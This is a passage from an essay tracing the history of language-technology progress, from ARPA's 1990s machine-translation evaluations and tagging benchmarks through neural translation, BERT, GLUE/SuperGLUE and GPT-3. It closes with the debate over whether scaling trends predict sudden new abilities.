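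IBM had discarded handwritten rules for choosing translations in favor of statistics, but Candide still used linguistic knowledge to make French and English easier to match. Before translating, it replaced verbs with their infinitives and a tense marker, and treated French constructions such as *il y a* as single words. It also rearranged "my aunt's pen" into an order closer to the French *le stylo de ma tante*. It translated names and numbers by rule.

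The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for Candide and two other research systems, and had outside evaluators test them alongside systems already in regular use. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes a 1993 test in which each system was given 22 texts, mostly about company mergers. Eleven native English speakers scored the fluency of each sentence from one to five without seeing the original. They also scored adequacy, which is how much of the meaning of a professional translation they could find in the machine's version. The evaluators converted both scores to a scale with a maximum of 1.

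For French, the main competitor was Systran, a commercial system built on dictionaries and handwritten rules that some considered the best in the world. The scores for unedited output were:

| System | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |

Candide's translations were in better English, but Systran's conveyed more of the meaning. This was impressive for a program in its fifth year of development. Systran was much older, and *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992* (Pigott 1993) covers sixteen years of work at the European Commission alone. Candide had also been trained mostly on parliamentary debates, which are poor training data for translating financial news.

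But Candide was not a jump in quality. Systran's fluency score had risen by 0.074 in a year, so Candide's lead of 0.040 in 1993 was equal to about six months of Systran's recent progress. In adequacy, Candide was more than a year behind. The new method also wasn't clearly improving faster. Between 1992 and 1993, Candide closed 14 per cent of its gap to a perfect score in fluency and 22 per cent in adequacy, while Systran closed 14 and 18 per cent. One year's change is too little to establish a trend for either system, but it doesn't suggest that rule-based translation had reached its limit.

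In January 1994 ARPA invited many more systems. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, report that XLT, a product of the company Socatra, beat Candide on every measure:

| System | Comprehension | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLT | 0.851 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| Candide | 0.781 | 0.524 | 0.638 |

The comprehension score is the share of questions about the text that readers could answer from the translation. White and colleagues don't explain how the commercial products worked, but most at the time relied on handwritten rules. Six years after IBM's first paper, then, a buyer who wanted French translated into English could still do better with an established product.

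These scores were also rather unstable. Systran had beaten Candide in comprehension in 1993, by 0.813 to 0.729, but in January 1994 it came last among the French systems with 0.684. The evaluators had changed the texts and the scoring formula for fluency and adequacy, and they found that the judge, the text, the subject and the order of the texts all affected the results. French was also relatively easy to translate from. No research or commercial system translating from Japanese scored above 0.223 in adequacy.

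### Tagging at 97 per cent

Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, shows progress within the statistical generation over a longer period. Researchers usually test taggers on the Penn Treebank, whose best-known part is about 1.2 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, labelled by hand with parts of speech and grammatical structure. Manning's *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011) gives his group's tagger scores for 2003 and 2011. Lecture slides from UT Austin give an earlier score and the best result as of 2019.

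| Year | Words tagged correctly | Errors per 1,000 words | Yearly fall in errors since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 96.9% | 31 | n/a |
| 2003 | 97.21% | 27.9 | 3.5% |
| 2011 | 97.32% | 26.8 | 0.5% |
| 2019 | 97.5% | 25 | 0.9% |

The comparison is rough, because the figures in the slides are rounded and may not refer to the same test sentences. Errors fell by about 1.1 per cent a year over the nineteen years, and at that rate they would take about sixty years to halve. The 2019 tagger was a neural network, so even a new generation of methods made little difference to tagging.

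The 97 per cent figure makes tagging look closer to solved than it was, because the test counts every punctuation mark and every word that can have only one label. Manning's best 2011 tagger labelled every word correctly in only 57 per cent of sentences.

Faults in the answer key accounted for many of the remaining errors. Manning examined 100 of these errors and found the key plainly wrong in 15.5 per cent and inconsistent in another 28 per cent. For example, it labelled "'30s" sometimes as a number and sometimes as a plural noun. In a further 12 per cent, the right label was unclear. He thought a tagger that looked at a few neighbouring words could plausibly have got 16 per cent right.

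Manning then wrote a couple of hundred rules to correct the treebank's labels, and his tagger's score rose from 97.32 to 97.67 per cent. This removed 13 per cent of the errors, whereas eight years of better features and methods had removed 4 per cent. The tagger itself had hardly improved, since much of the gain came from testing it against more consistent labels. Benchmark scores can therefore stall because the test's labels are too inconsistent to register better answers, even when the method can still be improved.

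Tagging was also an unusually bad case. In parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a whole sentence, Manning reports that dividing the treebank's categories more finely improved performance enormously, but the same technique was largely a waste of time for tagging.

### How quickly researchers changed methods

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, analysed about 12,500 papers in computational linguistics to see how research in the field had changed. Their program grouped words that tend to appear in the same papers into topics, then estimated how much of each year's writing belonged to each topic. The share of writing on probabilistic models began to rise around 1988. Statistical machine translation displaced older translation methods, and work on meaning and language understanding declined sharply between 1978 and 2001.

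The new methods came largely from outside the field. Of the ten papers from 1988 that most strongly matched the topics of probabilistic models and classification, six either concerned speech or had authors who had published on speech recognition, a branch of electrical engineering that had used statistics for years. Only one of the ten appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. Hall and colleagues measured vocabulary, which is only an indirect sign of what researchers believed. But Church reports in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that two independent surveys of papers at ACL meetings also found a dramatic shift to statistical work.

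Church helped bring about the shift. He recalls that in the early 1990s he and his allies only wanted "a seat at the table", and in 1993 they started a small workshop on large collections of text. It grew into a major conference, and over the years the differences between it and the ACL's own meeting largely disappeared. By 2011 he thought there was little room left for anything except statistics.

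Researchers changed their methods much faster than the measured quality of translation improved. Statistical methods had other attractions. Church says the field was receptive because it was in the middle of the AI winter and researchers expected the new approach to produce results reliably. Someone who had spent years on a program to understand stories might have nothing to show a funding agency, while someone whose tagger labelled a few more words correctly could report a measured improvement. A method that learned from examples could also be applied to a new language without writing a new set of rules, if enough translated text was available.

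### Shared tests and small gains

Church describes the strategy as picking "low hanging fruit". Researchers turned from problems that seemed to require general intelligence to simpler ones, such as tagging, that they could solve with the data they had. He defends this as better than doing nothing, but worries that his generation solved most of the easy problems and neglected to teach students about the harder ones.

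Church's main example is the relationship between distant words. In "The man who said that the reports were late is arriving today", the verb "is" depends on "man", eight words earlier. A model that looks back only one or two words will miss the connection. Church says that attempts to handle such cases usually fixed a few unusual sentences and broke more of the ordinary ones. If researchers judge programs by a single average score, such an attempt will appear to make things worse, even if the idea has more promise in the long run.

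Manning's experiment shows how a fixed test can discourage useful work. When he corrected only the training data, his tagger's accuracy on the development set (the part researchers use for trying out changes) fell from 97.28 to 97.21 per cent. When he corrected the development set as well, it rose to 97.75 per cent. Anyone who improved the training labels and followed the usual rules of comparison would have got a lower score. Researchers had noticed mistakes in the treebank for years, but fifteen years after the final version of the *Wall Street Journal* data, almost nobody had tried to correct them.

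Manning grants that there is a good reason to leave the data alone, because when everyone uses the same training and test sets, their results are directly comparable and other people can reproduce them. Without shared data, a dispute between linguists and engineers can easily become a matter of taste, with each side showing off the sentences its own program handles well, as Dostert did in 1954. In the ARPA tests, by contrast, outsiders chose the texts, the developers had to stop changing their systems before translating, and the judges had no stake in the outcome. The evaluators also broke the reference translations into short fragments so that the scoring would favour neither linguistic nor statistical systems.

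The case for shared tests is stronger than the case against them, especially in a field with such a long history of misleading demonstrations. The ARPA scores revealed weaknesses in IBM's method as well as supporting it, and a demonstration chosen by IBM would be unlikely to reveal those weaknesses. Shared tests do harm mostly when researchers keep one for too long, and researchers can repair or replace a test and still compare systems.

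## Neural networks and pretraining, 2013 to 2019

A statistical program that has counted "good lawyer" thousands of times learns almost nothing about "competent attorney", because it treats every word as a separate item. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a fast way to replace each word with a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. A small neural network starts with random numbers and adjusts them to better predict which words occur near each other. "Lawyer" and "attorney" occur near similar words, so they get similar vectors, and a program that learns something about one can apply it to the other.

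Word vectors gave researchers a new use for ordinary text that nobody had labelled or translated. However, each word had only one vector, so "pen" would have the same vector throughout Bar-Hillel's sentences about the box, the inkstand and the pen.

### Translation with attention

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google built a translation system from two neural networks. One converted the original sentence into a list of numbers, and the other generated the translation from that list, one word at a time. Statistical systems required engineers to combine separate models of translation, word order and the target language. The new system learned the whole task from sentences paired with their translations. But it had to represent every sentence, however long, with a list of the same length.

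Also in 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio proposed a way around this limit, called attention. The reading network keeps a vector for each word of the original, and the writing network looks back at all of them before it writes each new word. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, give the calculation. A small network scores how relevant each original word is to the next word of the translation. The system then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the vectors:

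weight of a word = exp(its score) / Σ exp(score of each word)

context = Σ (weight of each word × its vector)

Suppose the system is translating *la maison bleue* and has written "the". With invented scores, and vectors of two numbers instead of hundreds, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Vector | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *la* | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| *maison* | (4, 0) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
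| *bleue* | (0, 4) | 3 | 20.1 | 0.84 |

The weighted average is about (0.5, 3.4), which is close to the vector for *bleue*, so the system writes "blue". If *maison* then gets a score of 3 and *bleue* gets 1, the average becomes (3.4, 0.5) and the next word is "house". The network learns from examples which scores lead to good translations, so nobody has to write a rule that French puts the colour after the noun.

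### How fast neural systems won the WMT contests

WMT is an annual translation contest that in 2015 was still called the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation. Each year the organisers choose recent texts, mostly newspaper articles, for the competing systems to translate. Researchers from the competing groups then rank up to five anonymous translations of the same sentence. The researchers often disagree, so the organisers collect several hundred thousand comparisons and treat systems as tied if the comparisons don't reliably show which is better.

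*Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT'15* (Jean, Firat and colleagues, 2015) describes the neural system that the University of Montreal entered in the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation. The system came joint first from English into German, according to the official results in *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015). It ranked lower in the other four directions it entered, including tenth from Finnish into English.

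A year later the University of Edinburgh entered a neural system in eight of the twelve translation directions. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) ranked it first outright in four of them, to and from Czech and German. It tied for first in both Romanian directions and was in a five-way tie from Russian into English. But a rule-based system from the company PROMT won easily from English into Russian, as it had in 2015. Statistical systems from online services won both Turkish directions.

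*The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports that Edinburgh tied for first in 11 of 12 translation directions among systems that used only the contest's own training data. Johns Hopkins University still built older, phrase-based systems alongside neural ones for that year's contest (Ding, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2017, *The JHU Machine Translation Systems for WMT 2017*). At Canada's National Research Council, Lo, Chen and colleagues were surprised that their best Russian–English system was a phrase-based one that used a neural network to choose among its translations (*NRC Machine Translation System for WMT 2017*, 2017). Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that neural systems did badly when they had little translated text to learn from.

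In about two years, neural systems went from one shared first place to winning most translation directions. Translation quality improved less abruptly, because the first neural systems were worse than the phrase-based ones they later replaced. BLEU, the usual automatic measure, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human version. On a 2014 English-to-French test, Wu and colleagues list a phrase-based system at 37.0. An early neural system scored 31.5, and better handling of rare words raised this to 33.1. By 2016, the best single networks scored about 39.

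Many of the improvements were refinements rather than new kinds of network. For example, researchers at Edinburgh machine-translated news articles from the target language back into the source language and used the results as extra training pairs. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, report that this and a few other changes added 4.3 to 11.2 BLEU points to their basic neural systems. These gains are as large as the difference between the early network and the best ones of 2016 on the French test, although scores on different tests are not strictly comparable.

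### Google's human evaluation

In September 2016 Google published a comparison of its phrase-based translator with a neural replacement. For each of six translation directions, the researchers took 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. People fluent in both languages saw translations by the old system, the new one and a human, and rated each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Direction | Human | Phrase-based | Neural | Share of gap to human closed |
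|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 5.504 | 4.885 | 5.428 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.404 | 5.046 | 5.343 | 83% |
| English to French | 5.496 | 4.932 | 5.295 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 5.372 | 4.872 | 5.187 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 4.636 | 3.694 | 4.263 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.987 | 4.035 | 4.594 | 58% |

Google reported that its neural system reduced translation errors by about 60 per cent. That figure is the share of the gap in scores between the old system and human translators that the new system closed, not a count of errors. Measured against a perfect score of 6, the new system removed between 25 and 49 per cent of the old one's shortfall, or about a third on average, which is still a big improvement for a single release. The jump was much larger in the product than in the research, where neural systems had been catching up with phrase-based translation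 for two years. Users of Google Translate got the benefit all at once when the company switched their language over.

Wu and colleagues noted that their test used fairly simple sentences without their surrounding text, and that the raters did not always understand them. Human translations averaged only a little over 5, so either the translators or the raters were imperfect. A further round of training raised the BLEU score on a French test from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating slipped from 4.46 to 4.44, so the gain in BLEU did not reflect an improvement that readers noticed.

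In 2018 researchers at Microsoft claimed that their Chinese–English system had reached parity with professional translators. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) tested this claim by showing raters whole documents as well as single sentences, and the raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw the documents. Documents reveal inconsistencies that single sentences hide, since a system can translate a person's job title three different ways in three sentences without getting any one sentence wrong. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) adds that the result can depend on who the raters are and how the human translations were made. The systems had clearly improved a lot, but isolated sentences were no longer a hard enough test to compare them with professionals.

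### The Transformer and pretraining

Google's 2016 translation system could not process a word until it had processed the one before. This wasted much of the power of modern chips, which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. Training the English–French model took about six days on 96 graphics processors.

In 2017 another team at Google, led by Ashish Vaswani, published the Transformer, a network that avoids this sequential reading. It applies attention within the sentence, so that each word's vector becomes a weighted mixture of information from the other words, and it can do this for all the words of a training sentence at once. The network adds information about each word's position, so "the pen was in the inkstand" and "the inkstand was in the pen" give different results. The team reported a higher score than Google's earlier single models on the same French test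 after three and a half days of training on eight newer processors. Its main benefit for later work was making it practical to train much larger networks on much more text.

Four systems then showed in 2018 how to use a network trained on ordinary text for other tasks:

- ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, appeared in January. It trained a language model on general text and then fine-tuned it, meaning that it continued the training on a smaller set of labelled examples for a particular task.
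- ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, followed in February. It used language models to give each word a different vector in each sentence, so "pen" could at last have different numbers in different contexts.
- GPT, from OpenAI, combined fine-tuning with the Transformer in June.
- BERT, from Google, came out in October. GPT predicts each word from the words before it, while BERT learns to fill in missing words, so it can use the text on both sides.

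Before BERT, researchers often designed a separate network for each task and trained most of it from scratch. With BERT, they could add a small output layer to a network that already had a good deal of information about English, and fine-tune a copy for each task. One task, with only 250 training examples, is to judge whether a speaker is committed to a claim. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT was right 83.6 per cent of the time on this task, compared with 71.2 per cent for a program that averaged pretrained word vectors.

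### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Wang, Singh and colleagues had introduced the *GLUE* benchmark in April 2018 to measure this kind of general ability. It averages a system's scores on nine existing tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. It includes some tasks with few training examples, to favour systems that can use what they have learned elsewhere.

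*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured how well people do on the GLUE tasks. Paid non-experts who read brief instructions and 20 examples of each task averaged 87.1. The best system scored 83.9 on 24 May 2019, and by early July the record was 88.4. A machine therefore passed the human baseline during those six weeks, about eight months after BERT and less than fifteen months after GLUE appeared.

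| System | Published | GLUE score | Gain | Share of the original gap to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system with only word vectors pretrained | April 2018 | 63.7 | n/a | n/a |
| ELMo | February 2018 | 66.5 | 2.8 | 12% |
| GPT | June 2018 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 27% |
| BERT | October 2018 | 80.2 | 7.4 | 32% |
| Record on 24 May 2019 | May 2019 | 83.9 | 3.7 | 16% |
| Record in early July 2019 | July 2019 | 88.4 | 4.5 | remaining 14%, and 1.3 points beyond |

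BERT produced the largest single gain, but it covered only about a third of the distance to the human score. ELMo and GPT together had already covered nearly 40 per cent, and refinements after BERT covered the last 30 per cent. Nangia and Bowman give a launch score of 70.0 instead of 63.7, which would raise BERT's share to 43 per cent.

The refinements did more than BERT when measured by the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that each closed. BERT's score was 19.8 points short of perfect, and the July 2019 system closed 41 per cent of that gap, whereas BERT had closed 27 per cent of GPT's. Wang and colleagues attribute the progress on GLUE to larger models, more computing power, more data and better designs.

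SuperGLUE was introduced in May 2019 because GLUE had little room left to measure further progress. Its eight tasks were chosen partly because BERT did poorly on them and people did well. BERT's low score therefore resulted partly from how the tasks were chosen, and is not a measure of how far language technology in general had to go.

The word-vector program scored 44.3 on SuperGLUE, slightly worse than the 47.1 scored by always giving the most common answer. BERT scored 69.0, and extra training on related data raised its score to 71.5. The human score was 89.8. BERT alone therefore closed 54 per cent of the gap between the word-vector program and humans. Wang and colleagues expected the rest of the gap to be challenging to close.

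Google's T5 scored 88.9 in October 2019, five months later. T5 was also a pretrained Transformer, but its largest version had 11 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, about thirty times as many as the larger version of BERT. In January 2021 a group of Microsoft models called DeBERTa reached 90.3 and passed the human score. Pretraining with BERT accounted for a little over half of the gap, and most of the rest came from using similar methods on a larger scale.

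The human scores are also less reliable than they look. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), some of SuperGLUE's estimates rest on a sample of 100 questions per task, with five workers voting on each answer. Voting can raise the score above what a single worker would get. If each worker is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. But the workers had little training, and an expert might have beaten them. Passing 87.1 or 89.8 is good evidence that a system does well on these tests, but weak evidence that it understands English as well as a person does.

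### Shortcuts in the tests

It was also unclear how systems with high scores were getting the answers. In natural language inference, a common kind of task in both benchmarks, the system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Paid workers had written many of the second sentences and had fallen into habits, such as adding a word like "not" or "nobody" when they needed a contradiction. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed that a simple program that saw only the second sentence could choose the right one of three labels for 67 per cent of examples in one large collection and 53 per cent in another, called MNLI.

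McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems were using three other shortcuts. They built a test called HANS, which contains many sentence pairs on which each shortcut gives the wrong answer. The following examples show how this works:

| Shortcut | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The second sentence uses the same words | The judge was thanked by the senator. | The judge thanked the senator. |
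| Its words appear together in the first | The senator near the judge laughed. | The judge laughed. |
| It forms a complete clause in the first | If the judge resigned, the senator celebrated. | The judge resigned. |

Systems trained on MNLI, including BERT, did very poorly. They had apparently learned that a sentence usually follows from another if it repeats the other's words, which was often true in the training data. In 2019, the best systems also did poorly on the GLUE benchmark's own diagnostic sentences. They scored 0.42, while people averaged 0.80, and they did worse than chance on some sentences with "or".

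This is a strong objection to calling a GLUE score a measure of understanding, but a weaker one to the claim that BERT was a real advance. The earlier systems could use the same shortcuts, so shortcuts alone do not explain why BERT beat them by so much, although a better learner may also be better at finding shortcuts.

Later models kept improving on the difficult tests as well. Larger successors to BERT did better on HANS, though still worse than on ordinary examples. GLUE includes a task based on Winograd schemas, which require a system to use everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, similar to the knowledge of sizes needed in Bar-Hillel's example of the toy box and the pen. Until 2019, almost no system had done better than always guessing the most common answer. Within a few months, researchers raised the best score to 90.4 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent for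 people.

That improvement came from generating extra training examples, so it doesn't prove that the systems had acquired general common sense. BERT scored 64.3 per cent on SuperGLUE's version, slightly below the 65.1 per cent for guessing. But progress continued when researchers wrote tests without shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts didn't account for the whole rise in GLUE scores. The 2019 scores exaggerated how well the systems handled language, but the systems were getting better at it.

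### Whether 2018 was a discontinuity

BERT roughly continued the trend set by the models just before it, so it was not a discontinuity compared with them. ELMo, GPT and BERT each came out about four months after the one before. GPT scored 6.3 points more on GLUE than ELMo, and at that rate BERT's further 7.4 points would have taken just under five months. They took about four, which put BERT less than a month ahead of the trend. Two models make a very short trend, but they are enough to show that BERT looked more sudden to people who had missed GPT.

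The case for a discontinuity is stronger if all of pretraining counts as one event. The GLUE score rose by 16.5 points in roughly a year, from the best system with only word vectors to BERT. AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity is ten years ahead of trend. Since the gain itself took about a year, it would have to equal eleven years of progress at the earlier rate, which could then be no more than 1.5 points a year. GLUE did not exist before 2018, so nobody can check the earlier rate. Tagging had improved by less than 1.5 points a year, but it was close to its ceiling, while translation had been improving quickly since 2014.

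A slope change describes the period better than a level shift, after which progress would have returned to its earlier pace once researchers had adopted BERT. The record rose another 8.2 points in the nine months after BERT, or about 11 points a year, and T5 nearly closed the gap on SuperGLUE a few months later. Some of this speed came from larger models and bigger computing budgets rather than better methods. But pretraining gave researchers a reason to spend the money, because a larger model trained on more text would improve at many tasks at once.

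## GPT-3 and the dispute over sudden abilities, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI tested this on a larger scale than anyone else. In February 2019 it announced GPT's successor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Fifteen months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had almost the same design but 175 billion parameters.

### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

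Unlike researchers who used BERT, Brown and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so GPT-3's parameters stayed fixed after pretraining. They described the task in the model's input text, called the prompt, usually with 10 to 100 solved examples, and let the model continue the text. In one task, the model had to remove stray characters from a word. The prompt was a list of lines such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession", and the last line stopped at the equals sign. GPT-3 completed such lines correctly about 67 per cent of the time with a hundred examples, 45 per cent with one, and 8 per cent with only an instruction. The researchers called these settings few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot.

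GPT-2 could already attempt tasks without fine-tuning, but it usually did very badly. It answered 4 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 per cent for GPT-3. In a few cases GPT-3 beat every fine-tuned system. It scored 86.4 per cent on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the previous record was 68.0. With fewer than eight examples per task, it outscored a fine-tuned BERT on SuperGLUE, though it came close to the fine-tuned T5 on only two of the eight tasks. It also did badly at comparing sentences, and was no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

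It's unclear how much of this was new ability. The LAMBADA examples mainly showed the model that the answer should be a single word, and they raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points while lowering the smallest model's by almost 20. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous critic nost (2021) argued that people confuse a model getting better at a task with it only getting better at guessing which task the prompt calls for. nost also pointed out that few-shot GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT 500 times smaller, and concluded that most of the advance had come with the smallest of the new models.

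This argument is good for the tasks in SuperGLUE, and it fits the large gains that came with BERT. It is weaker as evidence that GPT-3 changed little, since anyone who could describe a task could now try it within a minute. nost later withdrew some of the post's claims, and the forecast that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning now looks wrong, although the later models were also trained in new ways.

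### Scaling laws

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a much larger model would be better. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as its developers increase its size, its training text or the computation they spend on it. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the relationship in its basic form, known as a scaling law:

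L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation, and L∞ is a floor below which no amount of computation can reduce the loss, because some of what people write next is impossible to guess. Researchers estimate L∞, A and α from the results of smaller models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that α is small in many experiments with language models. If α is 0.05, ten times the computation removes 11 per cent of the loss above the floor, and a thousand times removes 29 per cent. Progress along such a curve is smooth, but each further step takes far more computation than the last.

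Some of Kaplan and colleagues' trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the width and depth of the network made little difference. Brown and colleagues then extended the trend relating loss to computation by another two orders of magnitude and found at most a slight departure from it. *The Pile* (2021) also reports a clear scaling law for the GPT-3 models on a different collection of text, which suggests that the larger models were not just picking up quirks of their training text.

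Still, nobody could have been sure that the curve would continue. Scaling laws summarise past results, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says the reason for the power law is still unclear. GPT-3 was good evidence against some researchers who had argued, from the small gains on LAMBADA when a model's size was doubled, that adding more hardware and data was not the way forward.

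### How far ahead of the trend GPT-3 was

GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as the largest comparable model before it. Brown and colleagues list the earlier sizes, in round numbers:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Multiple of the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | 100 million | n/a |
| BERT | October 2018 | 300 million | 3 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 5 |
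| Megatron (Nvidia) | September 2019 | 8 billion | 5 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | 1.4 |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 10 |

From GPT to Turing-NLG, the size of the largest language model grew 170-fold in 20 months. At that rate, a further tenfold increase would have taken nine months. GPT-3 reached it in three, about six months ahead of the trend. If the trend starts with Megatron instead, growth was slower and GPT-3 was about a year early.

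Parameter count is only a rough guide to how much computation a model took to train. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) uses a common approximation of six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations. The GPT-3 models were trained on little text for their size, so one with about 3 billion parameters took roughly as much computation as RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT with 355 million parameters.

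The Penn Treebank gives the cleanest comparison of perplexity because its text is older than the modern internet and so was less likely to be in the training data. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had 20.5, so GPT-3 gave the right next word about 1.75 times as much probability on average. One forecaster who plotted the earlier Penn Treebank records estimated that ordinary progress would have taken another one or two years to reach GPT-3's score. That lead is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold but sizeable for a language model.

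### Christiano and Shah against Yudkowsky and Branwen

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, held a long written debate about whether AI would advance gradually or abruptly. Yudkowsky was responding to an essay by Christiano. After the transcript came out that November, readers and both debaters began arguing about what GPT-3 had shown.

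Christiano thought GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. In his view, the interesting claim about GPT-3 was that the trends would continue, and they had, both in perplexity and on individual tasks. He thought the people who were wrong were those who had predicted, on weak arguments, that the trends would break.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, had made a related argument about spending. OpenAI noticed a regular relationship between computation and loss, and paid for more computation to follow it further. Any jump would then have to come from a jump in investment, and Shah didn't think GPT-3 had been one. He also considered an extreme case, a secret national project that had been running for five years and cost $1 trillion, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of the largest AI projects at the time. Budgets for computation were growing so fast that even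 this project would have been slightly under four years ahead. One objection is that several of the discontinuities AI Impacts found, including nuclear weapons, also came with enormous spending. Shah accepted this, but argued that a jump in spending is easier to predict than a jump in technology.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had argued early on that larger models would keep getting more capable, replied that GPT-3 astonished people because it could learn a task from a prompt, not because of its perplexity. Nobody had been able to tell from the loss curve that this would happen, or at what size. Branwen asked what perplexity a model would need to solve Winograd schemas, to support a profitable company or to break into computers, and nobody could say. He also asked for a forecast from 2018 that few-shot learning would appear at roughly GPT-3's scale, but nobody produced one.

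Yudkowsky agreed with Branwen. He argued that the smooth curves didn't help predict the events he cared about, because nobody knew where on the curves those events fell. He worried that people would still be pointing to smooth curves as the world ended.

Christiano answered that he was happy to use trends to predict revenue, jobs or scores on any current benchmark, but was sceptical of a kind of progress that nobody could propose a way to measure. Others on his side found it suspicious that the smooth quantities were easy to measure and the jumpy ones were not. They also noted that gradualists had not forecast GPT-3's abilities in 2018, but had not predicted that they were impossible. Yudkowsky's side had not predicted when those abilities would arrive either.

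The two sides were largely talking about different metrics. Brown and colleagues' results show how much the choice of metric matters. All the figures below compare GPT-3 with the next largest model in its family, which was about a thirteenth as large.

| Test | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| People telling its news articles from real ones (chance is 50%) | 55% | 52% |
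| Two-digit addition | about 50% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | under 10% | 26% |
| Reversing the letters of a word | close to 0% | close to 0% |

The same increase in size barely changed how convincing the articles were, greatly improved three-digit addition, and did not improve word reversal. The researchers searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the sums.

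Christiano and Shah are more convincing that GPT-3 did not break the trend, since it came only somewhat early on perplexity and size. But Branwen makes the better case that the trend was not enough to forecast what mattered. A forecaster of go programs could extend the line of past ratings to the human champion's rating and read off a date. Language models had a similar line, but nobody knew what level it had to reach for any particular ability.

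### The list of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), a group mostly at Google, named these unexpected gains in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a chart, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it.

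One of their examples is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, including history, mathematics and law. Models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer, which had up to about 10 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on average. Models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations did far better, an improvement that a forecaster could not have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

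The scale at which an ability appears also depends on what counts as having it. Wei and colleagues say that three-digit arithmetic emerged in the GPT-3 family at 13 billion parameters, and Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes the model of that size as suddenly able to add. Brown and colleagues found that this model got fewer than one in ten three-digit sums right. That is clearly above chance, but most people would not call it being able to add. By a stricter standard, the ability appeared only in the full GPT-3.

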